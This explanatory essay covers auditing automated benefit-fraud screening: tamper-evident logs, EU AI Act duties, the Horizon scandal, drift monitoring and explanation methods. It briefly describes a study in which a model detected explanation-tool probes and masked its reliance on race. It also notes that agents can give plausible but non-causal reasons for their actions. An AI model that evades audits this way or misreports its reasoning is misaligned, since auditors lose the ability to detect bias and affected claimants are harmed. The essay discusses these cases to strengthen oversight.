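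The zero for agents applies only to systems in which one language model divides a task among others, which may delegate it again. It does not cover more restrained agents, like the customer-service one described earlier. For agents that delegate, a trace has to connect each step to the one that caused it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) lists the fields that one experimental system records, including the parent event, the accountable owner, the verification result and the reason for any blocked step. Such links help only if every agent supplies them. If one of the agents is another company's model, the organisation may see only its answer. An agent's account of its reasons is also weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did.

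### How a tamper-evident log works

A trace is of little use in a dispute if the organisation could have rewritten it. Tamper-evident logs make rewriting detectable by using a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and constructing other data with the same hash is practically impossible.

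1. The software writes the first record and calculates its hash, h₁.
2. It writes the second record, adds h₁ to it, and calculates the hash of the two together, h₂.
3. Every later record includes the previous hash in the same way, so that hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function.
4. At set times, such as every night, the city sends the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps a court or an auditor.
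5. To check the log, anyone with a copy recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the hash that the outsider holds.

If an official later changes the March score from 0.83 to 0.93 to make the stop look less marginal, the hash of that record and every hash after it change. The chain then no longer matches the hash the outsider holds. Without the outsider, the official could recalculate the later hashes and leave a consistent log. An official can still alter a day's records undetected until the city sends that night's hash to the outsider.

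The method reveals changes but cannot stop them. According to teaching material from Tampere University, a hash chain also exposes deletion without preventing it. An official who erased the whole log would be caught, but the records would be lost.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the records since the outsider received the hash. It doesn't show that the records were true when the software wrote them, so if the payroll feed delivers a misleading income, the log will preserve it. It also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an event that the software never recorded leaves no break in the chain. For this point, Brandes relies on work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that records written only by the organisation under audit can't show that it left nothing out. To test completeness, the city's auditor would need a separate source, such as the bank's list of payments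 that failed to arrive.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main logging duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is in use.

Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for systems that screen benefit claims, so their logs could meet the general duty without containing everything an appeal officer needs. Article 12 also does not mention tampering, although Solozobov treats tamper-resistant recording as one of its requirements.

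Article 19 requires providers, the bodies that build or supply a system, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the bodies that use a system on people (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). In both cases the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change it.

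Six months may be too short a retention period for the city. A claimant accused of fraud a year after the March decision would need a record that the city could by then have deleted. Because its system is partly meant to detect fraud, the city could reasonably argue for keeping traces until the last date for an appeal or prosecution has passed. None of these three provisions gives the claimant a right to read the log. Article 86 of the Act gives some affected people a right to an explanation, which is different from the underlying record.

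### The Horizon records

The British Post Office had extensive records, but they were of very little help to the people it accused. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches were run by self-employed subpostmasters, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they make it up. Over the following years, prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, secured more than 900 convictions for offences such as theft and false accounting.

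Fujitsu kept a central archive of branch transactions, along with logs of known errors and the work done to fix them. Its own staff could consult all of these. The Post Office could request archive data, but had to pay extra for requests beyond the number its contract covered. Subpostmasters could see recent transactions and reports at their own branch, usually going back only a few weeks. As a group, they obtained the error logs only during a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, years after many of the convictions.

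In December 2019 the High Court ruled in that case that errors in Horizon had created false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. In many of those cases the Post Office had never obtained the archive data before prosecuting. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by legislation in 2024.

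Better protection against tampering would not have solved this. Fujitsu already used checksums, a simple relative of the hash chain, to detect changes to archived files. A checksum could confirm that a file had not changed since it was archived, but a file containing a false shortfall from a software error would still pass. The error logs were more useful to the defence because they gave a reason to doubt the figures.

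The accused had some legal rights, as English law required prosecutors to disclose material that might undermine their case. But the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, so the accused depended on their opponent to look for evidence that would help them. The courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In terms of the four conditions, the information existed, but it did not reach people with the authority and the motive to use it until long after the trials.

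### Cost, privacy and excess data

Storing detailed traces would cost the city little, although cost is the usual objection to them. The city makes about 100,000 decisions a year. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, so a year of traces would take up between 0.5 and 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Joining the supplier's records to the city's would probably cost far more than storing them. The objection is stronger for very fast systems, as Solozobov estimates that full records become infeasible above about 100,000 decisions a second.

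Privacy is a harder problem, because a trace of a benefit claim contains details of someone's income and family, and data protection law requires organisations to keep no more than they need. By default, the Decision Event Schema stores a hash in place of personal data. An appeal officer could use the hash to confirm that a payroll entry was the one the screen used, but could not read the entry if the original no longer existed. This would be useless for the March claim, where the double payment has to be visible. Solozobov's alternative is to encrypt the details and keep the key separately, so that authorised people can read them and the city can erase them by destroying the key.

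Traces of an automated system can also be used to monitor the staff who work with it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 worked for organisations that recorded information about the systems automatically, and 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log that recorded every edit would reveal such changes, but it would not reveal that a caseworker had entered a convenient reason instead of the real one. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and mostly had up to five years' experience, so the figures are only a rough guide.

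More data can make a record less useful if nobody can find the relevant part. In the survey, the most common reason for keeping records, given by 74% of respondents, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Logs designed for engineers tend to be full of processing times and error codes, and an appeal officer may not find the threshold in them. The city would do better to choose the fields based on the decisions that a trace should support. It could keep the payroll entry, the score, the threshold and any override without recording every click the caseworker makes.

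### When a trace governs

A trace becomes part of substantive governance when someone entitled to act on it, or the person affected, can obtain and use it in time. Brandes makes the related point that challenging a decision requires a good record, but the record creates neither a right to challenge the decision nor a procedure for doing so.

For the March claim, the stop letter could name the payroll entry that raised the score and tell the claimant how to get the trace. The claimant would recognise the double payment at once and could send in a payslip. An appeal officer with access to the same trace could confirm the mistake and restore the payment before the rent fell due. If the supplier held the trace and took eight weeks to release it, the claimant would already have missed two rent payments. The city's contract should guarantee access within days, and the officer needs the power to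 restore a payment without the supplier's agreement. The officer could also pass the case on so that the city can search other traces for the same problem.

The city could go further and resume any payment for which it cannot produce an adequate trace by a fixed deadline. This would let some fraudulent claims through when records went missing, so the city might limit the rule to payments that people need for food or rent. But the consequences of a missing record would fall on the organisation that should have kept it, whereas in the Horizon prosecutions they fell on the accused.

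## Drift evaluation: noticing that a system no longer works as tested

An appeal officer can learn from a decision trace why the city stopped the March claim, but not whether the city stops more honest claims than it did a year ago. Finding that out requires comparing many cases over time. The supplier's figures, 70% of fraudulent claims flagged and 2% of honest ones, come from an earlier test. Drift is a change after deployment in the data, or in the link between the data and the truth, that can make such test results misleading.

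### What can change after testing

The inputs may change while their relation to the outcome stays the same, which engineers call covariate shift. Suppose a delivery company opens in the city and thousands of riders with irregular pay start to claim benefits. A rider is no more likely to commit fraud than anyone else with the same records, but the supplier trained the model on few such records, so the model's scores for riders may be inaccurate.

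The base rate, here the share of claims that are fraudulent, may change even if honest and fraudulent claims each look the same as before. If the police broke up a fraud ring and fraud fell from 2% of claims to 1%, the screen would still flag 70% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 claims, it would flag 700 fraudulent ones and 1,980 honest ones, so precision would fall from 41.7% to 26.1%. The software would separate the two groups as well as before and flag fewer claims, but nearly three in four of the claims it stopped would come from honest claimants.

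The relation between the inputs and the correct answer may also change, which engineers call concept drift. Suppose the city stops counting holiday pay as income. Payroll records look the same as last year, but a gap between recorded and declared income that used to suggest fraud may now be lawful, and the model still treats it as suspicious.

| What changes | In the city | What the city could see before it knows the outcomes |
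|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More claimants with irregular pay | The new pattern of pay |
| Base rate | Fraud falls from 2% to 1% | Flags fall from 3,360 to 2,680 a year, for which there could be other reasons |
| Relation between inputs and truth | Holiday pay no longer counts as income | Nothing, if the inputs stay the same |

These types overlap. When fraud becomes rarer, for example, the probability that a claim with a particular record is fraudulent usually falls as well.

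The last row of the table is a mathematical limit that better tools can't remove. A monitor that uses only inputs and scores must give the same reading whenever those are the same, even if the true outcomes have changed. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. The study trained a simple model on loans from 2008, ran it on each later year up to 2018, and tracked its inputs and scores with four monitors. In one version of the experiment, the recorded outcomes of between 3% and 25% of the loans were reversed and the inputs left alone. None of the monitors' readings changed. This was bound to happen because the monitors never used the outcomes, so the experiment mainly checks that the software works as expected.

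A broken data feed can also look like a real change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, more of them will probably cancel. But recorded listening also falls if the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, even though nobody's habits have changed. The city would have the same problem if its payroll feed lost half its records and thousands of claimants appeared to have stopped earning. Retraining the model might be right if earnings had really fallen, but not if the records were missing. Data lineage can help distinguish the two cases by showing which table failed to load.

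### The population stability index

Banks have long monitored their credit models with the population stability index, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) calls the most widely used measure of its kind. An analyst divides the cases into bins, such as ranges of scores, and compares each bin's share of cases now with its share in a reference period:

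PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

The sum runs over all the bins, and no term can be negative. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

Suppose the screen begins to flag 3% of honest claims instead of 2%, and nothing else changes. Wrongful flags rise from 1,960 to 2,940 a year, and the flagged share of all claims rises from 3.36% to 4.34%. The calculation below uses two bins, flagged and not flagged.

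| Bin | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.0336 | 0.0434 | 0.0098 × ln(0.0434 / 0.0336) = 0.0025 |
| Not flagged | 0.9664 | 0.9566 | −0.0098 × ln(0.9566 / 0.9664) = 0.0001 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | about 0.003 |

The number of honest people who lose their payments has risen by half, but the index is at about a thirtieth of its lowest alarm level, 0.1. It would reach that level only if the screen stopped about 9,750 honest claims a year, five times as many as at the start. The index stays low because it measures how much of the whole population has moved, and the harm falls on a small part of it. Dividing the scores into more bins can raise the index, but not by much if only the few highest scores have moved.

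A simple tally of flags would work better. Flags would rise from about 65 a week to about 83, or from 258 to 334 over four weeks, while chance typically moves a four-week total by only about 16. An analyst with a spreadsheet would probably notice within about a month. The automatic halt at 130 flags a week, suggested earlier for a faulty payroll feed, would miss this slower change. The tally wouldn't show whether fraud or false positives had increased, but it would give the city a reason to investigate some of the flagged claims to find out.

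The index is also unreliable in small samples. If nothing has changed, its average value is roughly (number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. A district office that sorted 100 claims a week into ten bins and compared them with a much larger baseline would get about 0.09 on average from chance alone. Chance can also hide a real change. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one variable's average index was above the 0.25 level, but 27.5% of the simulated data sets gave a value below it.

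### Too many alarms

Other monitoring schemes fail in the opposite way, by raising so many false alarms that staff soon learn to ignore them. Suppose the city tests 50 features every day for a change since the reference period and treats a result as significant at the 5% level. Even if every feature is stable, the tests will produce 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day on average, or more than 900 a year. If the features are independent, at least one alarm will go off on 92% of days.

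A common correction divides the 5% among the 50 tests, so each uses a level of 0.1%. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) includes corrections of this kind in its design for monitoring AI agents, whose behaviour can shift without a change to their code when a supplier updates the underlying language model. The monitors compare an agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with its earlier ones. For the city, the correction would reduce false alarms to one every 20 days. That is still about 18 a year, because the correction accounts for the number of features but not for testing them again every morning.

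Many alarms that correctly detect a change are also useless. With enough data, a test can detect a difference far too small to matter. Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in use, in which every test for a change in distribution gave a highly significant result, but none of the results had practical importance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, also notes that a change in the data may not affect a model's performance.

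In the Lending Club experiment, the stability index for the inputs was above 0.5 in every year after 2008, even before Solozobov introduced any fault, because borrowers and lending standards had changed. From 2011 on, the combined monitor rated every year "critical", with or without an artificial fault. Solozobov argues that the underlying readings could still distinguish the faults from natural change, but the difference showed only in comparison with a copy of the same data without the fault, which a bank monitoring a live model would not have. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because it kept the 2008 model for ten years, which few lenders would do.

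### Late, missing and distorted outcomes

True outcomes would settle most of these questions, but they often arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. If the city's investigations took three months, the rise from 2% to 3% would stop about 245 more honest claims before the outcome of the first affected case was known. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov calls this "feedback failure", meaning that the outcomes exist but do not reach the people in charge in time to help them.

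Some outcomes remain unknown. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The city investigates only the claims it flags, so missed fraud could double from 600 to 1,200 cases a year without changing any figure the city collects.

The outcomes the city does observe can be misleading. Suppose it counts every stop as correct unless the claimant wins an appeal, and only 30% of the 1,960 wrongly stopped claimants win. The city would record 588 errors among 3,360 flags and report a precision of 82.5%, about twice the true figure. Making appeals harder would raise the reported precision even if the screen stayed the same.

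The system's own decisions also feed back into its data. If the screen flags one district more often, investigators will find more fraud there, partly because they look there more. If the supplier then retrains the model on those findings, the model will give the district even higher scores. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar loop in agents that adjust their own limits, where sparse data about a group leads to stricter thresholds, the thresholds block more actions, and the system treats the blocked actions as further evidence against the group. The city can weaken the loop by investigating a random sample of all claims and keeping those results separate.

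### Tests for harmful change

Ordinary significance tests assume that someone looks at the data once. An analyst who looks every day and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks, and recent versions track a model's errors rather than its inputs, so a harmless change in the inputs should not trigger them. Much of this work builds on a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas:

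1. Before deployment, the organisation estimates the model's error rate on cases with known outcomes and calculates an upper bound for it, U₀.
2. It chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the increase in errors it is prepared to accept.
3. As new outcomes arrive, it updates the average error rate since deployment and a lower bound for that average, Lₜ. The bound is wide enough to allow for continual checking.
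4. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + ε.

The organisation also sets the maximum probability that the test will raise any false alarm during the whole time it runs. The city would then no longer get false alarms every day.

The method needs true outcomes, which are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore combine a few checked cases with many unchecked ones. A second model guesses the outcomes of all the cases, and the checked cases show how far its guesses distort the error rate. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

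error rate = rate on unchecked cases, using guesses + (true rate − rate using guesses) on checked cases

The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the guesses are poor, although good guesses make the estimate more precise. In a test with increasingly noisy images, one checked case and 15 unchecked ones arrived at each step, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only checked cases raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm. In a second test, on a language model that answered questions, errors passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only checked cases raised one at about step 530.

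The improvement is useful but modest, since most of the delay remained. These experiments also accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would delay alarms further. Averaging since deployment also delays alarms when a system has worked well for a long time. If the city's screen flagged 2% of honest claims for a year and then jumped to 3%, the average would take another year to reach 2.5%. The city could restart the test every quarter, but each restart would add a new risk of a false alarm.

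### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods try to detect harmful changes without true outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict which cases the first would get badly wrong, and raised an alarm when such cases became more common. The method detected 83% of artificial harmful changes, but only 48% of those in American census data, where models trained on one state were applied to people from other states and years. Its protection against false alarms assumes that the second model won't start to flag more of the cases the first gets right, which nobody can check without true outcomes.

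*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead uses disagreement between models as a warning sign and includes tests on healthcare data. Its guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied between runs. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which concerns medical imaging, explains that no method can determine how well a model performs from unlabelled cases without some assumption that links the validation data to the new data. That assumption may be reasonable when a hospital changes its scanner, but it would fail for the city on the day holiday pay stopped counting as income.

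Leest and colleagues apply the changes they observe in the population and the data feeds to older cases with known outcomes, then measure the model's performance on them. When they simulated missing data in the streaming example, estimates that assumed unchanged accuracy were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 3 for their method. The method had a considerable advantage, because they had introduced the faults themselves and usually specified which ones were present. In a 12-week illustration where true outcomes took 37 days to arrive, the method still missed a sharp decline in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled from the week before.

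The method may be more useful for deciding what to repair. In week 6 of the illustration, a failed link to customer profiles affected a large share of the records, but fixing it would have helped very little. A change in how payment methods were coded mattered more, so an engineer who handled the largest alarms first would have started with the wrong problem.

### The sepsis alerts of 2020

A model from the software company Epic provided an early example of drift in a deployed system. Many American hospitals used it to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Wong, Cao and colleagues compared its alerts at 24 hospitals before and after Covid-19 arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though patient numbers fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Covid patients had fevers and other signs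 that the model used to predict sepsis.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision because of spurious alerts. The hospital therefore had people who could notice the problem and people who could stop the system.

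The model had not worked well before the pandemic either. A separate study at Michigan, by Wong, Otles and colleagues, examined 38,455 hospital stays, mostly from 2019. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. A drift monitor that used 2019 as its reference period would have treated this performance as normal. The city should test its screen on its own claims before it starts monitoring the screen for change.

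### When monitoring becomes control

In each of these cases, the monitor provides information, which is only one of the four conditions for control. To meet the other three, an organisation has to decide on a threshold, an owner, a deadline and an action before an alarm goes off. Morgan proposes a design like this, with threshold triggers, human intervention and rollback on top of the drift monitors, but has not tested it. The city's version of such a plan could be quite short.

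| Element | The city's plan |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of the month's flagged claims that investigators find to be honest |
| Threshold | 65% |
| Owner | The head of the benefits department |
| Deadline | Two working days after the monthly figure arrives |
| Action | Flags no longer stop payments until a caseworker has checked the claim |

At present, 58% of flagged claims are honest. With about 280 flags a month, the monthly figure would exceed the 65% threshold by chance in about one month out of 80. If the screen began to flag 3% of honest claims, the true share would rise to 68%, and the monthly figure would exceed the threshold in about six months out of seven. This trigger detects only deterioration, so the city would still need a separate limit on how many wrongful stops it will accept.

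The city needs to settle these points before an alarm goes off. Afterwards, the supplier can blame the season, the analyst can ask for another month of data, and the head of the department can say that switching off the screen would look like an admission of failure. Any of them might be right, but 57 honest claimants would lose their payments each week while they discussed it.

### Monitoring rules in Europe and America

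The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act (European Commission, *Article 72*). They must follow a written plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the requirements that providers must check their systems against don't apply until December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

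Article 72 specifies no alarm level, deadline or action. A supplier could comply with its wording by analysing the city's figures every quarter and filing the results. The article also depends on data that deployers "may" provide, although here the city, not the supplier, knows which flagged claims turned out to be honest. The city's contract should therefore require both parties to share the data.

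Deployers have a stronger duty. Article 26(5), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to consider that a system may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". The article specifies who must act and what they must do, but it doesn't specify a threshold, so a city that has never set one can more easily say that it had no reason for concern.

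A related problem in American medical-device law is how to let a product change without a new approval each time. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit statutory power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and not to release an update that fails them.

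The AI Act has a similar provision, at least as it stood before the amendments of July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a continuously learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before accepting it, whereas under the Act, providers of most other high-risk systems, including those for public benefits, assess their own systems.

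The American plans come closer to control because someone outside the company has to accept the criteria in advance. But the plans mainly let manufacturers change a device. They don't generally require a manufacturer to withdraw or repair a device when its performance falls below a set level, though other rules on unsafe devices may. The city could include both the FDA's advance criteria and Article 26's duty to suspend in its contract.

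### Needless shutdowns

Fixed triggers can shut down useful systems needlessly if they use a badly chosen measure. A rule that suspended the Lending Club model whenever the stability index for its inputs exceeded 0.25 would have suspended it every year from 2009 to 2018, whether or not its predictions had become worse. Triggers should therefore depend on errors wherever outcomes are available, and an alarm based on inputs alone should lead to an investigation.

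Solozobov suggests responses ranging from more manual review to a full rollback, depending on the severity and the type of decision. Under the city's plan, the screen would keep scoring claims after an alarm, but caseworkers would check about 65 flags a week before any payment stopped. If each check took a week, a false alarm would mean paying about 27 fraudulent claims a week for an extra week each, while 38 honest claimants a week would keep their money. On the figures above, false alarms would happen about once every seven years.

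Some systems are dangerous to switch off. Halting software that calculates and pays benefits could leave every recipient without money, so the prescribed action might be to keep paying last month's amount. Marín and Chaudhary propose that automatic responses should only tighten an agent's limits, with shutdown as a last resort, partly because an attacker could otherwise trick the system into relaxing them. They have not yet tested the design. In the city, the safer way to tighten would be to limit the fraud screen's power to stop payments. Lowering the fraud threshold would also look strict, but it would stop more honest claims.

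Fixed triggers can still leave room for judgement. For example, the head of the benefits department might know that a new group of investigators had misread the rules and cleared too many claims. The plan could let the head keep the automatic stops running by giving written reasons within the two days. Otherwise the pause would begin by itself, even if the head was away.

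## Explanation: what it must do for the person, the reviewer and the auditor

Suppose the city's screen stops payment on another claim, which has two unusual features: payroll records show more income than the claimant declared, and the claimant's address changed last month. When the claimant calls to ask why, an honest official could give three different answers.

The official might describe how the system works in general, saying that it compares claims with payroll and address records, calculates a score and stops payment at 0.8. That is true of every claim, so the caller learns nothing about this one. The official might instead explain what caused this output, saying that the income mismatch and the address change together raised the score to 0.9. Or the official might try to justify the decision by citing a rule that lets the city suspend payments on reasonable suspicion of fraud and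 arguing that these two facts meet that standard.

The cause of a decision often differs from its justification. "The score was above the threshold" correctly explains why a payment stopped, but gives no reason to think that stopping it was right. An official might also discover a forged payslip a week later, which would justify the stop even though it played no part in the decision. Most technical tools for explaining models deal only with causes, but people who have lost a payment usually also want to know the justification.

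### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced an output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. It can be either without the other.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns an explanation that was plausible but probably inaccurate. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances inadequate. When CK asked the agency how it had reached that result, it supplied a score indicating very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, a method that is easy to understand and sounds fair. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information contradicted the profile behind the refusal.

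Anyone with access to a model can test an explanation by changing the inputs. If a letter cites the income mismatch, removing the mismatch from a copy of the claim should lower the score, and changing anything the letter leaves out should make little difference. A letter that cited only the income mismatch would fail this test, because removing the address change also lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5. CK had no access to the model, so could not run this test.

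How an explanation looks is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues examined heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. When they replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, some popular methods still produced very similar maps.

### What each reader needs

| Reader | Question | What would help | What would not |
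|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | What do I have to show to get the payment back? | The data used, the changes that would have altered the result, the rule relied on and the appeal deadline | A list of model weights |
| Reviewer | Is this flag wrong? | The payroll and address records, and any relevant facts the model lacked | A persuasive summary |
| Auditor | Does the screen fail many people in the same way? | The causes of many decisions, and access to the model to check them | One well-explained case |
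| Developer | What needs repair? | The path from a data feed or feature to the error | The legal ground for the stop |

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers a confidence score and a clear rationale so that they can judge whether a system's logic is sound. Auditors and developers can compare explanations over time if the city stores each one when it makes the decision. Morgan calls this "explanation delta analysis". If address changes suddenly began to account for twice as much of the average flagged score, the city would have a reason to check its address data.

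A single document is unlikely to serve all four. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the personal data, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer. An auditor could make good use of this material, but most people who are refused a phone contract could not.

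### Two correct explanations of one score

The following table shows how the screen would score four versions of the claim.

| Income mismatch | Address change | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Continues |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Continues |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Continues |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Stops |

One widely used method divides the score among the factors. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the proceeds of a joint effort. The calculation adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

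1. If the income mismatch comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a rise of 0.3. The address change then adds 0.4.
2. If the address change comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, a rise of 0.1. The income mismatch then adds 0.6.
3. The average for the income mismatch is (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45.
4. The average for the address change is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25.

The two values add up to 0.7, the gap between the base score of 0.2 and the actual score of 0.9. Separately, the factors would add only 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 comes from their combination, and the method splits it equally between the two factors.

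A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Without the income mismatch the score would have been 0.3, and without the address change it would have been 0.5. Both are below 0.8, so removing either factor would have kept the payment going.

Both explanations are correct because Shapley values divide the score among the inputs, while a counterfactual explains the decision, which also depends on the threshold. If the city lowered the threshold to 0.4, the Shapley values would stay at 0.45 and 0.25, but removing the address change would no longer preserve the payment.

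Shapley values also don't show what would happen if a factor disappeared. A claimant who subtracted 0.25 from 0.9 would expect a score of 0.65 without the address change, but the real score would be 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, that claimant would wrongly conclude that disputing the address was pointless.

The two explanations suggest different appeals. A letter based on Shapley values would give income as the main reason, and the claimant would probably start by asking a former employer for payslips, which could take weeks. A letter based on counterfactuals would show that disproving either factor is enough. If the address "changed" only because the council renumbered the building, the claimant could send the tenancy agreement the same afternoon. The city should therefore list both counterfactuals, because a letter that mentioned only income would be accurate but would lead the claimant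 to make the slower appeal.

Neither method shows whether the flag was a mistake. The Shapley values would be the same for a real move and for a renumbered building. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on recent research, describes a German paper that makes the general point that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision about someone was wrong.

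The claimant might have a better argument that neither method would suggest. People who move for a new job often get a raise at the same time, so the combination of a new address and higher pay, which the model treats as most suspicious, may be ordinary. If the city accepted this objection to the justification, everyone who moved for work would benefit, whereas correcting an address helps one person.

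### When methods disagree

Two analysts who use the same method can still get different answers if they compare the claim with different cases. The calculation above started from an ordinary claim with neither factor. An analyst who compared the claimant with other people who had recently moved would start from 0.3, and would attribute 0.6 to the income mismatch and nothing to the address change. That result is also correct, but a claimant who received it would not learn that the address change mattered.

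Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which features mattered most in a given prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met the problem in their own work, and practitioners tended to resolve it with rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more basic limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For reasonably complex models, some standard methods, including one based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. This result concerns the worst case, so the methods can still be useful, but advice based on their output should first be tested on the model.

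A supplier could exploit this freedom. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending entirely from race. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, run a model on many slightly altered cases. The researchers trained a second component to recognise those artificial cases, so that the system would answer them using a rule based on an innocent feature. In most cases, the tools then reported that feature as the most important. The city's auditor should therefore choose and run the test cases instead of accepting explanations prepared by the supplier.

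### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations could still be worthwhile if they helped reviewers notice mistakes. In one of the better experiments, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose invented patients with acute breathing failure. Some cases came with a diagnosis from an AI model, and half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray regions that influenced it. The researchers deliberately biased some of the predictions, for example by making the model diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. In those cases the heat map highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians.

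| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI prediction | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary AI prediction with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased AI prediction with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They faithfully showed that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image, but most clinicians didn't draw the right conclusion. The clinicians were completing an online survey, and might look more carefully with real patients.

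Bansal and colleagues also found, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered logic questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were.

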